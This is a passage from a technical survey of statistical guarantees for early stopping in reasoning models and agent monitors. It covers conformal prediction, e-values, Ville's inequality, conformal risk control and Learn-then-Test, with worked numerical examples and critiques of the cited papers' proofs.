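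Zhou and colleagues instead claim coverage of 1−α separately for questions whose correct answer appears at some turn and for questions where it never does. The first claim doesn't follow, because the system can stop at the first turn on a question whose correct answer would have appeared at the second. According to their method section, they leave such questions out when they set the frequency threshold, but the guarantee includes them. Suppose the correct answer would eventually appear for 100 of 200 questions, and α = 10%. The budget allows 10 premature stops. If all 10 are among those 100 questions, and the frequency threshold misses the correct answer for 9 of the other 90, coverage among the 100 is 81%. Over all 200 questions the error rate is 9.5%, still within the target.

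With a finite calibration set, even the overall guarantee isn't exact, because the shares c and c_t are estimates. The error in c matters little, though. With 300 calibration questions and c near 60%, the standard error of c is nearly 3 percentage points, and an error of that size changes the 4% budget by about 0.3 points.

A more basic problem is that MiCP uses the same calibration questions to set the stopping thresholds and to compute scores at the stopping points those thresholds produce. Calibration questions therefore help determine where they stop, while a new question does not, so their scores are not exchangeable with its score. The threshold at each turn also depends on which questions continued past the earlier turns. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) addresses a similar problem by calibrating each stage on a separate group of cases that passed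 all the earlier stages.

The proof also uses the (m−1)α/m quantile of m calibration scores, and whether this meets the target miss rate α depends on how the rank is rounded. With m = 102 and α = 5%, rounding up selects the sixth-smallest score and gives a miss rate of 6/103, or 5.8%, while rounding down selects the fifth-smallest and gives 4.9%.

The description is also inconsistent about the stopping score. MiCP calibrates its stopping thresholds on entropy, which falls as the answers agree more, but the stopping step compares those thresholds with the frequency of the most common answer, which rises. This may be a slip in notation, but taken literally, it would mean the per-turn budgets don't control how often the system stops.

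MiCP's guarantee is therefore approximate, though the approximation may be good, and measured coverage was at or above the target in nearly all of the tests. A developer who wants an exact guarantee could set the stopping thresholds on one group of questions, freeze them, and run the whole system on a second group. Each question in the second group gets a single score:

- the frequency of the correct answer, if it appeared before the system stopped;
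- plus infinity, if it never appears and the system reached the last turn;
- minus infinity, if the system stopped too early.

The ⌊(n+1)α⌋-th smallest score is the frequency threshold. If that score is minus infinity, or if (n+1)α is below 1, the system must run every question to the last turn and return all the sampled answers along with "Can't Answer". This version needs no estimate of c or c_t, but it leaves fewer questions for each step.

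## Methods that stay valid at every stopping time

Most methods in the previous section set their thresholds using calibration runs. A monitor can also check for trouble after every step without a calibrated threshold if its developer knows exactly how the scores behave on runs that go well. Statisticians call such a check anytime-valid, meaning that its guarantee holds at any stopping time the user chooses based on past data. Papers on conformal prediction use the same term for several other guarantees, only some of which cover a system that halts partway through a task.

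### E-values and running evidence

An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis, the claim that a test is designed to refute. For a monitor that must avoid false alarms, the null hypothesis is that the current run will succeed. Formally, an e-value is a nonnegative quantity, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

An e-value works like the payout on a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most $1. A payout of $20 or more can then happen at most 5% of the time, because a higher probability would by itself push the average above $1. In general, by Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α when the null hypothesis is true.

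This covers a single look at the data. For repeated looks, Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, describe multiplying e-values together. Each step t adds a new e-value E_t, whose expected value is at most 1 given the earlier ones, and the running evidence is

M_t = E_1 × E_2 × … × E_t, with M_0 = 1.

In betting terms, the gambler stakes the whole payout again at every step. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of M at the next step is never above its current value, so M is called a test supermartingale. It is also a test martingale if the two values are always equal.

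An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the null hypothesis is true. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives an equivalent definition: for every distribution that the null hypothesis allows, there is a test martingale that the process never exceeds. E-processes therefore include all test martingales, as well as some other processes.

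Suppose a verifier flags 40% of the steps on runs that will succeed and 80% of the steps on runs that will fail, independently at each step. A flag is twice as likely on a failing run, so it multiplies the evidence of failure by 2. A step without a flag is a third as likely on a failing run (20% against 60%), so it divides the evidence by 3. On a run that will succeed, the expected multiplier is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 1, which makes the evidence a test martingale.

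### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to every step at once. For a test supermartingale, if the null hypothesis is true,

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at some step t) ≤ α.

The proof is short:

1. Pick a last step T. Stop at the first step where M_t reaches 1/α, or at T if it never does.
2. The expected value of M when the process stops is at most 1. Each further bet is fair or unfavorable, and the decision to stop uses only the past, so no stopping rule can turn the sequence of bets into a profitable one.
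3. Let p be the probability of reaching 1/α by step T. Those runs contribute at least p × 1/α to the expected value, and the others contribute at least zero. So p/α ≤ 1, which means p ≤ α.
4. This holds for every T, so it also holds for runs of unlimited length.

In the verifier example, five flags in a row raise the evidence to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32. With α = 0.05, the monitor halts the run at the fifth step, when the evidence first passes 1/0.05 = 20. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the run.

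The actual false alarm rate is somewhat below 5% because the evidence overshoots 20. It crosses by doubling, so it is between 20 and 40 when the monitor halts. Any sequence of flags that pushes the evidence past 20 is therefore 20 to 40 times as likely on a failing run as on a successful one. Every failing run would cross 20 if it went on long enough, so between 2.5% and 5% of successful runs ever cross.

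### What happens when the null distribution is an estimate

The multiplier in the example is a likelihood ratio, p₁(x)/p₀(x), where p₁ is the probability of the observation x on failing runs and p₀ is its probability on successful runs. Brannath and Fischer show that its expected value on a successful run is the sum of p₀(x) × p₁(x)/p₀(x) over all possible observations. The p₀ terms cancel, leaving the sum of p₁, which is 1. The terms cancel only if the p₀ in the ratio is the true distribution of observations on successful runs.

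Suppose the developer estimates from a small sample that the verifier flags 40% of steps on successful runs, but the true rate is 46%. The expected multiplier is then 0.46 × 2 + 0.54 × 1/3 = 1.10, so the evidence against a successful run grows by 10% per step on average.

An estimated null distribution makes e-values only approximate and raises the rate of false rejections, as Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*. Ville's inequality still gives a bound, but a weaker one. If the expected evidence can grow by a factor of 1+ε at each step, the bound over T steps rises from α to α(1+ε)^T. The reason is that dividing M_t by (1+ε)^t gives a proper test supermartingale again. With α = 5%, the bound rises as follows:

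| Expected growth per step | Bound over 20 steps | Bound over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 6% | 14% |
| 5% | 13% | above 100% |
| 10% | 34% | above 100% |

With 10% growth per step, the bound after 20 steps is 1.1^20/20, or about 34%. To get back to 5%, the monitor would need a threshold of about 135 instead of 20, and the developer would have to know the size of the estimation error.

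This bound is a worst case. In the verifier example with a true flag rate of 46%, the evidence raised to the power 0.71 is a test martingale, so Ville's inequality limits the false alarm rate to 20^(−0.71), or about 12%, for runs of any length. That is far below 34% but still more than twice the stated rate.

Errors in p₁ do less damage. The cancellation works for any p₁ that the developer fixes in advance, so a bad guess about failing runs doesn't raise the false alarm rate. Instead, the monitor detects failures later or misses them. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) illustrates this with coin flips, where the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. If the coin lands heads 65% of the time and p₁ is correct, the log of the evidence grows by about 0.046 per flip, so the evidence passes 20 after roughly 65 flips. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time but p₁ assumes 80%, the evidence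 shrinks even though the coin is biased.

Fitting p₁ to the same data used in the test breaks the guarantee. A simulation in the same paper generated 10,000 sequences of fair coin flips, stopping each one when the evidence reached 20 or after 500 flips. The likelihood ratio test wrongly rejected the fair coin in 4.2% of sequences when p₁ was fixed, and in 22.5% when p₁ was chosen by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that best fits the observed flips.

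Developers of agent monitors rarely know p₀, the distribution of whole sequences of verifier scores, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio. Because the threshold 1/α is valid only for an exact e-process, they then set the threshold on separate calibration runs.

Conformal methods avoid the problem by using exchangeability as the null hypothesis. Under exchangeability, the distribution of the ranks is known exactly, so nothing has to be estimated.

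### Four guarantees with one name

Consider a developer whose model answers mathematics questions and who keeps collecting labelled questions to recalibrate it. "Anytime-valid" could mean that a guarantee survives any of four decisions:

- when to stop reasoning about one question;
- when to stop adding questions to the calibration set;
- when to stop serving new groups of users, each with its own calibration questions;
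- which error rate to state after seeing the prediction sets.

The last of these isn't about time at all, but it uses the same mathematics. A guarantee for one decision doesn't generally cover another.

### Steps within a single case

The guarantee of Li and colleagues' COINS method holds even when the system chooses when to stop within a single case. COINS removes a fixed total number of high-scoring examples over several stages, and drops a candidate answer if the new case is among them. The probability that the true answer is missing from the set at any stage is ⌊(n+1)α⌋/(n+1), where the brackets mean "round down", so it is at most α.

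The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable and that no scores are tied, although random tie-breaking removes the need for the second condition. The developer must also train the scoring functions on separate data. Calibration cases need scores at every stage, but the new case needs them only up to the stage where the system stops.

Li and colleagues show that this procedure is itself an e-process. With 19 calibration examples, α = 0.1 and one removal at each of two stages, the evidence against a candidate answer starts at 1. If the first removal takes the new case, the evidence rises to 1/α = 10 and the answer leaves the set. Otherwise it falls to 10/19. For the true answer, the first removal is equally likely to take any of the 20 cases, so the expected evidence after the first stage is 1/20 × 10 + 19/20 × 10/19 = 1. If the new case also survives the second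 removal, the evidence falls to zero, because no removals remain to reject the answer.

In a simulation with three stages, 1,000 calibration examples and a target error rate α of 10%, calibrating each stage separately missed the true answer in 9.9% of cases at the first stage. By the third stage, it had missed the answer at least once in 21.3% of cases. COINS stayed close to 10% and produced smaller prediction sets than splitting α evenly across the stages.

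Li and colleagues also tested the method on 366 patients, each with one of six skin diseases. The first stage used 12 clinical features, and the second added 22 features from a biopsy. The system stopped when its set contained at most one disease.

| Method | Patients with a miss at any stage | Average size of final set |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration at each stage | 15.7% | 0.850 |
| Even split of α | 8.4% | 0.935 |
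| COINS, equal removals | 10.0% | 0.913 |

The averages are below 1 because some sets are empty. An empty set is always wrong, but Li and colleagues count it as a decision and suggest replacing it with the most probable disease. Final sets here are only about 2% smaller than with splitting α, and the average cost per patient is almost the same.

The choice of when to remove examples mattered more. Suppose a clinical assessment costs 1 unit, a biopsy 2, and a case that remains unresolved another 5. Splitting the removals equally across stages cost an average of 1.65 units per patient. Learning the split from separate data to minimize cost put 84% of the removals at the first stage and reduced the average to about 1.49. Learning it to minimize the size of the final set put 95% of the removals after the biopsy and raised the average to 2.85, but to two decimal places the final sets were no smaller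 than with an equal split.

In a long chain of thought, the number of removals limits how many stopping points can rule out answers. With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.1, there are 100 removals in total, so if the model has 200 possible stopping points, at least half of them can't rule out any answer.

Jazbec, Forré and colleagues (2023), in *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets*, take a different route to the same kind of guarantee. They use a confidence sequence, which is a series of sets that all contain the truth with probability at least 1−α. Their model puts a probability distribution on the weights of each output head. At exit t, it multiplies the evidence against answer y by

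p_t(y | x) / p(y | x, W_t).

The numerator is the probability of y averaged over all possible weights, and the denominator is its probability under one random draw of weights, W_t. An answer leaves the set when its evidence exceeds 1/α. The sets are nested, so an answer that has left cannot return at a later exit.

The evidence against the true answer is a test martingale only if the weights are drawn from a distribution already updated with the new case and its true answer. Nobody has that answer in deployment, so Jazbec and colleagues draw the weights from the distribution based on the training data alone. This approximation errs in the unsafe direction. The average of 1/p is never less than 1 divided by the average of p, so the expected multiplier for the true answer is at least 1, and it exceeds 1 whenever that answer's probability varies with the weights.

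They prove that the probability of a miss at any exit so far is at most

α + √(1 − e^(−D)),

where D adds up, over those exits, how much the two weight distributions differ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. With a large training set, one more example hardly changes the weights, so D is small. But it has to be very small for the bound to be useful. With α = 5%, D = 0.01 already gives a bound of 15%, and keeping the bound at 6% requires D to be about 0.0001.

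Measured coverage stayed high on three image datasets, but the prediction sets were up to about twice as large as those from standard methods. Part of that coverage came from tuning. Jazbec and colleagues used held-out images to choose a setting at each exit that kept the true label in the set at the desired rate. Coverage was worse for every method on one of two sentence-similarity datasets, where the training and test data differed more.

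The sets can also become empty on inputs unlike the training data. Jazbec and colleagues treat this as a useful warning, but a user who stops just before the set becomes empty gets no warning and may mistake a small set for a confident prediction. On one synthetic dataset, intervals were narrower in a gap between training regions than in regions with plenty of data.

### Growth of the calibration set

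A developer who labels questions until the prediction sets look small enough also chooses a stopping time from the data. Here the sample size depends on the data, but each case still produces one finished prediction.

In *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026) guarantee coverage of at least 1−α at whatever sample size the developer stops. They prove that this guarantee holds exactly when the lowest coverage the prediction sets reach at any sample size averages at least 1−α over repeated data collections. The proof requires cases to be independent and from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

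The method sets its threshold at a higher calibration score than split conformal prediction does. The developer divides the allowed error rate among possible sample sizes in advance and can assign more of it to the sizes where stopping is most likely. The intervals are wider than those from split conformal prediction, especially at small sample sizes, but as the sample grows they approach the width that would be possible if the distribution were known.

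Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla simulated 100 data streams of 100,000 observations each and recorded the lowest coverage in each stream. With a 90% target, this minimum averaged 83.8% for split conformal prediction and 89.0% for their method. With an 85% target, the averages were 76.8% and 83.6%. Their method fell short of both targets by small amounts, each nearly three standard errors.

The sign of one term in the published correction formula may explain them. The term is proportional to 2α−1, which makes the correction smaller whenever α is below one half. But coverage that averages 90% varies further below its mean than above it, so the correction should be larger.

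*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) addresses the same decision with a stricter guarantee. Risk control means choosing a threshold that keeps the expected loss below a target. The loss could be a missed answer or the share of a photograph's true labels that the prediction set leaves out. With probability at least 1−δ, the paper's method keeps the risk at or below α at every sample size, for the calibration data that the developer actually has. The cases must again be independent draws from one distribution. The loss must be bounded and must not increase when the set gets larger.

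The method subtracts a safety margin from α before choosing the threshold. To compute the margin, it divides the possible sample sizes into ranges that double in length, gives each range a share of δ, and applies Ville's inequality within each range. With α = δ = 10%, the margin is about 3.4 percentage points at 1,000 examples and 1.2 points at 10,000. A guarantee that holds only at a sample size of 1,000 fixed in advance needs a margin of about 2.4 points. Below 53 examples, the margin is larger than α, so the method returns an uninformative set.

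The margin shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n), and Hultberg and colleagues prove that no margin of this type can shrink faster. The average of independent draws keeps deviating from its mean by about that much, however large n gets. With a smaller margin, the risk would almost surely exceed α at some sample size.

### Successive batches of cases

In *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) consider data that arrive in batches, such as patients from one hospital after another. Each batch has its own calibration cases and one new case. The distribution can change between batches, but the cases within a batch must be exchangeable given the earlier batches. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1−α, the prediction sets for all the new cases contain the truth, however many batches there are.

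Ordinary conformal sets can't guarantee coverage at every stopping time. With independent batches and 85% coverage in each, the probability that all of the first 50 sets are right is about 0.03%. Splitting the total error rate α equally among batches requires knowing the number of batches in advance. A developer could instead give each batch a smaller share than the one before, for example α/(t(t+1)) for batch t, but with α = 0.15 the fiftieth batch would then need almost 17,000 calibration cases.

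Gauthier and colleagues use conformal e-prediction, which builds prediction sets from e-values instead of ranks. Their e-value is the new case's score divided by the average score of all n+1 cases in the batch. The n+1 possible ratios average 1, and exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to have any of them, so the e-value's expected value is 1. Multiplying these e-values across batches gives a test martingale. A candidate answer stays in the current set if the product, including the candidate's own ratio, is below 1/α.

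The sets can be much larger than those based on ranks. In a single batch with 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, this method excludes an answer only if its score is at least the sum of the 19 calibration scores. With 999 cases, the score must be at least about ten times the calibration average.

The experiment used handwritten characters from 50 writers, with each writer as a batch and 62 possible labels. Target coverage was 85%, and measured coverage was 94%. Most sets were fairly small, but some contained all 62 labels. These full sets occur when the evidence from earlier batches has fallen close to zero. If that evidence is 0.1, the current ratio must reach about 67 to exclude a label, but the ratio is always below n+1. A writer with 65 or fewer calibration images would therefore get a set with every label. Gauthier and colleagues chose a scoring function that made such drops in evidence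 less common on this dataset, but they have no theory for why it works.

### An error rate chosen after seeing the data

The same e-value allows a user to choose the error rate last. Gauthier and colleagues let the rate, written α̃, depend on the calibration data and the new input, for example by taking the smallest rate that gives a set of at most five labels. For exchangeable cases, they prove that

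E[ P(miss | α̃) / α̃ ] ≤ 1.

On average, the actual error rate divided by the stated error rate α̃ is at most 1. This holds because a miss means that the e-value is at least 1/α̃. A quantity that equals 1/α̃ when there is a miss and 0 otherwise therefore never exceeds the e-value, whose expected value is at most 1.

Under this guarantee, cases with a stated error rate of 5% can be wrong more than 5% of the time. If a system states 5% for half its cases and 20% for the other half, the cases marked 5% could be wrong 10% of the time, provided that the others were never wrong. If it states 5% for only one case in twenty, all of those cases could be wrong.

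In *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025), the user sets a maximum prediction set size, which can depend on the input, and the method finds the error rate α̃ needed to stay within that limit. To estimate the expected value of α̃, the method treats each calibration example in turn as the new case, finds the rate needed for that example, and averages the results. Under some conditions on the scores, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration examples.

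The user gets a small set but lower coverage, which the method reports as 1 minus the expected value of α̃. That figure relies on an approximation that works well only if α̃ varies little. Suppose α̃ is 1% for half the cases and 30% for the other half, an average of 15.5%. The exact inequality would still hold if the system never missed in the first half and missed in 60% of the second, for an overall error rate of 30%. In the earlier paper's experiments on handwritten characters, coverage did stay above the approximate figure.

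### Which guarantees cover a halt midway through a task

Only guarantees that hold across the steps within a single case cover a system that halts midway. COINS and the running maximum from the previous section give exact guarantees of this kind for prediction sets, while the confidence sequence of Jazbec and colleagues gives only an approximate one. For a monitor, an exact e-process bounds false alarms at every step without needing a maximum run length, but it requires the true distribution of scores on successful runs.

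A guarantee that holds as the calibration set grows isn't enough, because the four-exit counterexample loses coverage even with unlimited calibration data. But the developer can combine it with a guarantee over exits. The methods of Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla and of Hultberg and colleagues accept any fixed scoring function, so the score can be the true answer's worst score over all exits. The system can then stop at any exit, and the developer can stop collecting data at any sample size, without losing coverage.

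Treating the steps of one task as batches doesn't work. The batch method needs the true answer to each earlier case before it can build the next set, but the steps of one task share a single answer that nobody knows yet.

Choosing the error rate after seeing the data doesn't by itself allow early stopping, because the proof requires an e-value that is valid when the system stops. An exact e-process provides one. Suppose a monitor's evidence is 12 when the run ends. That is below the threshold of 20 for a 5% false alarm rate, but the operator can still report that it passed the threshold of 10 for a 10% rate. Because the operator chose that rate after seeing the data, the guarantee is weaker and holds only on average.

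## Setting the stopping threshold for a chosen error rate

Most reasoning models return a single answer rather than a prediction set, so the developer calibrates λ, the confidence at which the model stops. The goal is to find the lowest λ that keeps an error rate below a target α. Lowering λ saves more tokens, but the model usually stops on more wrong answers.

### Four error rates

The developer first has to decide which errors count. Suppose a model stops early on 400 of 1,000 questions, and 40 of those early answers are wrong. Letting the model finish reasoning on all 400 corrects 20 of the 40 wrong answers but makes 5 of the 360 correct ones wrong.

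| Error rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped-and-wrong: wrong early answers as a share of all questions | 40/1,000 | 4% |
| Wrong among stopped: wrong early answers as a share of early answers | 40/400 | 10% |
| Lost-correct risk: share of all questions that only full reasoning gets right | 20/1,000 | 2% |
| Accuracy drop: accuracy of full reasoning minus accuracy with early stopping | (20 − 5)/1,000 | 1.5 points |

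Wang and colleagues calibrate the stopped-and-wrong rate in *Conformal Thinking*. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) use the accuracy drop for early-exit networks in *Fast yet Safe*. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) bound the lost-correct risk of reasoning models in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*. In their example, the correct answer to a problem about two people's ages is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and its trial answers after 256, 384 and 512 tokens were 112, 119 and 109. Stopping at 256 tokens would lose the correct answer, while stopping at 512 would keep it.

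The accuracy drop cannot exceed the lost-correct risk, because the accuracy drop subtracts the questions that the model gets right only when it stops early. Neither rate measures the accuracy of full reasoning. If the model also gets 300 of the other 600 questions wrong after reasoning to the end, all four rates stay the same.

A developer without labels can measure how often the early answer differs from the final one, which Jazbec and colleagues call consistency risk. In the example, 25 early answers certainly differ from the final ones. For the other 20 wrong early answers, the final answer is also wrong but may not be the same, so the rate is between 2.5% and 4.5%.

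The error rate can be much higher among questions that stop early than across all questions. If 200 of 1,000 questions stop early, a bound that limits early wrong answers to 5% of all questions allows 50 of those 200 answers to be wrong, or 25%.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) tests a model that has to answer mathematics problems within a token cap. The system withholds an answer if the least probable tokens in it were too improbable. On the Omni-MATH problems, with a cap of about 4,000 tokens and a target of wrong answers on at most 6.5% of all problems, the system submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of problems and right answers to about 16.6%. It met its target, but about 26% of the answers it submitted were wrong.

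### Conformal risk control

Chen and Li set their threshold with conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. For lost-correct risk, it works as follows:

1. For each threshold λ, count the calibration questions that early stopping would lose. Call this number k.
2. Accept λ if (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where n is the number of calibration questions.
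3. Use the lowest accepted λ.

With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% target, a threshold passes if it leads to a loss on at most 49 of them. The "+1" counts the new question as a loss in advance. The method also handles losses other than 0 or 1, as long as they have a known upper limit. Split conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 if the prediction set doesn't contain the true answer and 0 otherwise.

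The proof starts with the threshold the developer would pick if they already knew the new question's losses, which is the lowest one at which the average loss over all n + 1 questions is at most α. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most α. The real threshold is at least as strict, because the developer sets it by assuming the new question has the largest possible loss. If a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any question, the expected loss at the real threshold is also at most α.

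This last step requires the loss to be monotone in the threshold for every question. Reasoning models can violate this because a stricter threshold makes the model reason longer, and it may abandon a correct answer, as it did on five questions in the example.

The guarantee can fail even if the average loss is monotone. In a counterexample from Angelopoulos and colleagues, losses at different thresholds are independent. Suppose there are 100 thresholds, each with a 10% chance of a loss on any given question. Never stopping early incurs no loss, so the average loss is flat and then falls to zero. With 100 calibration questions and a 5% target, a threshold passes if it has at most four losses. Each threshold has a 2.4% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 91%. The expected loss is therefore about 9.1%, nearly twice the target.

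Real thresholds are much less independent because neighboring ones stop most questions at the same step, so the excess should be far smaller. But the counterexample contradicts Jazbec and colleagues' proposition in *Fast yet Safe* that conformal risk control needs only a monotone average. Their proof treats a threshold that depends on the new case as independent of it.

One way to restore the guarantee is to count a question as lost at λ if the model would lose it at λ or at any stricter threshold. This makes the loss monotone, but it also counts losses that would not occur at λ itself. Applying the same correction to the average loss instead of to each question overcounts less. For that version, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove only that the risk approaches the target or less as the calibration set grows.

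More recent work bounds how far the risk can exceed the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives finite-sample bounds for any bounded loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) derives such bounds from stability, meaning how much removing one example from the calibration set changes the risk. The most general of these bounds is loose, allowing an expected risk about 7.5 points above the target with 1,000 independent calibration questions and 101 thresholds.

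The bound can be much tighter for the error rate among stopped questions. That rate isn't monotone either, because a stricter threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones. Angelopoulos turns it into an average over all questions, in which a wrong early answer counts as 1−α, a right early answer as −α, and a question with no early answer as 0. If this average is at most 0, the error rate among stopped questions is at most α.

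Suppose α = 10%, there are 999 calibration questions, and removing one of them moves the threshold by at most five places in the ranking, on average. The average loss can then exceed α by at most 0.9 percentage points. Dividing this excess by the share of questions on which the system stops early gives the excess error among those questions, which could be as high as 4.5 points if the system stops early on a fifth of them. The published corollary omits this division.

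### Upper confidence bounds

Conformal risk control, like split conformal prediction, bounds risk only on average over calibration sets. If that average equals the 5% limit, nearly half of the calibration sets can produce a threshold whose true risk exceeds 5%.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give a stricter guarantee: the true risk is at most α with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set. At each threshold, the developer computes an upper bound on the true risk that holds with probability at least 1−δ. The developer then chooses the lowest threshold for which this bound and those at all stricter thresholds are below α. The calibration questions must be drawn independently from the distribution the system will face.

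The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed loss rate. With n = 1,000 calibration questions and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a threshold meets a 5% target only if it produces losses on at most 11 of them. For losses that are either 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound, which allows up to 38.

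The difference is largest in small samples. If stopping at a threshold causes no errors on the calibration questions, conformal risk control needs 19 questions to accept that threshold at a 5% target. The binomial bound needs 59, and the Hoeffding bound needs 600.

The accuracy drop is harder to bound because its loss can be −1, when the model answers a question correctly if stopped early but incorrectly after full reasoning. Jazbec and colleagues extend a betting-based bound to such losses. The five questions of this kind in the example then offset some of the errors caused by stopping early, so the method uses an observed rate of 1.5% instead of 2%.

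### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each candidate, take as the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds α.
3. Compute a p-value. If the candidate loses k of n questions, this is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success rate α is at most k.
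4. Certify candidates with a procedure that limits the chance of certifying any unsafe one to δ.

The developer can then choose any certified threshold, even by comparing token savings on the same calibration questions. With probability at least 1−δ, all the certified thresholds are safe, and the developer's choice among them doesn't affect this guarantee.

Step 4 can use the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of N candidates at level δ/N. Fixed-sequence testing is usually more powerful. It starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds even if the risk isn't monotone, although the procedure may then stop too soon and miss a better threshold.

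On a fixed list of thresholds, the upper confidence bound method is equivalent to testing from strict to lax and stopping at the first failure, because it accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. Bates and colleagues assume a monotone risk in their theorem, but they don't need that assumption when the list is fixed.

| Method | What stays at or below 5% | Must the risk be monotone? | Losses allowed in 1,000 questions |
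|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Risk averaged over calibration sets | Yes, on every question | 49 |
| Upper confidence bound, Hoeffding | Risk for at least 95% of calibration sets | No, on a fixed list | 11 |
| Upper confidence bound, exact binomial | Risk for at least 95% of calibration sets | No, on a fixed list | 38 |
| Learn-then-Test, fixed sequence | Risk for at least 95% of calibration sets | No | 38 |
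| Learn-then-Test, Bonferroni over 100 thresholds | Risk for at least 95% of calibration sets | No | 28 |

Jazbec and colleagues recommend upper confidence bounds over Learn-then-Test for early exit, partly because earlier work combined Learn-then-Test with a bound that ignores the benefit of stopping before further computation turns a correct answer wrong. This limitation comes from the bound, not from Learn-then-Test, which works with any valid p-value.

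Learn-then-Test can also certify the error rate among early answers, by testing only on the calibration questions the system answers early. In the example, 40 errors among 400 early answers certify an error rate of at most 13% with 95% confidence, but not one of at most 12%.

### The assumptions behind Conformal Thinking

Wang and colleagues use Hoeffding upper confidence bounds to set an upper threshold for answering and a lower one for giving up. They assume both risks are monotone, set the thresholds one after the other, and choose among several confidence signals.

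#### Monotone risks

Risk isn't necessarily monotone just because more reasoning improves accuracy on average, though that is the usual argument. Jazbec and colleagues make this argument for networks whose accuracy rises from exit to exit.

Raising the confidence threshold can increase the stopped-and-wrong rate even when overall accuracy improves with more reasoning. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions, with its confidence checked once during reasoning and again at the end. On 500 of them, it is 85% confident at the first check and always right. By the second check, its confidence is 95%, but it has changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. On the other 500, its confidence stays below 80% while the number of right answers rises from 300 to 420. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But raising the threshold from 80% to 90% confidence makes the first group stop at the second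 check instead of the first, so the stopped-and-wrong rate rises from zero to 2%. This can happen because accuracy at each check is an average over all questions, while changing the threshold affects only the questions that stop at a different time.

The assumption is even harder to justify for the lower threshold. Wang and colleagues raise this threshold along an S-shaped curve as the model uses up its token budget, and they assume that the risk is monotone in the curve's slope. If the curve's midpoint is halfway through the budget, a steeper slope lowers the threshold in the first half, making the model less likely to give up, and raises it in the second half, making the model more likely to give up. There is therefore no general reason to expect the risk to move in only one direction.

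#### Several signals

The signals include the model's confidence in its trial answer, its uncertainty about the next token, the output of a trained probe and the number of tokens so far. The algorithm accepts every combination of signal and threshold whose own upper bound meets the target, even if some stricter thresholds fail. It then keeps the accepted combination that wastes the least reasoning.

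Each bound is valid for one combination fixed in advance. Any one unsafe combination passes with probability at most δ, but the chance that at least one passes can be much higher when there are hundreds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest dividing δ by the number of combinations, but they do not do so in their experiments.

With their bound, the correction would raise the margin from 3.9 to 6.7 points for four signals, 100 thresholds per signal and 1,000 calibration questions, so no threshold could meet a 5% target. In one experiment they calibrate on only 50 questions. At δ = 5%, the margin there is 17 points without the correction and would be 30 points with it.

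Dong and colleagues use a less strict correction, running a separate fixed-sequence test for each type of stopping rule and dividing δ only by the number of types. With four types, 1,000 questions and a 5% target error rate, a threshold passes if it produces at most 34 errors, compared with 38 for a single type.

#### Two thresholds in sequence

The lower threshold has its own loss, the share of remaining reasoning steps at which the model would have had the right answer. If the model gives up at step 6 of 10 and would have been right at two of the five steps from 6 to 10, the loss is 2/5.

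Wang and colleagues first set the upper threshold as if the lower one did not exist, then hold it fixed while setting the lower one. They concede that this approach loses some theoretical rigor. They also warn that the upper threshold's guarantee can fail if the lower threshold causes the system to abandon a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

That warning applies to the error rate among stopped questions, which their method does not calibrate. Suppose the lower threshold makes the model give up on 100 of the 360 questions it would have answered correctly, and on none of the 40 it would have got wrong. The error rate among answered questions rises from 10% to 40/300, or 13.3%, but the stopped-and-wrong rate stays at 4%. Giving up can only remove questions from the group that reaches the upper threshold, so it can't increase the stopped-and-wrong rate.

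The bound for the lower threshold assumes that the upper threshold doesn't depend on the calibration questions, so it no longer strictly applies if the developer uses the same questions for both steps. MiCP has the same problem. Using new questions for the second step would solve it.

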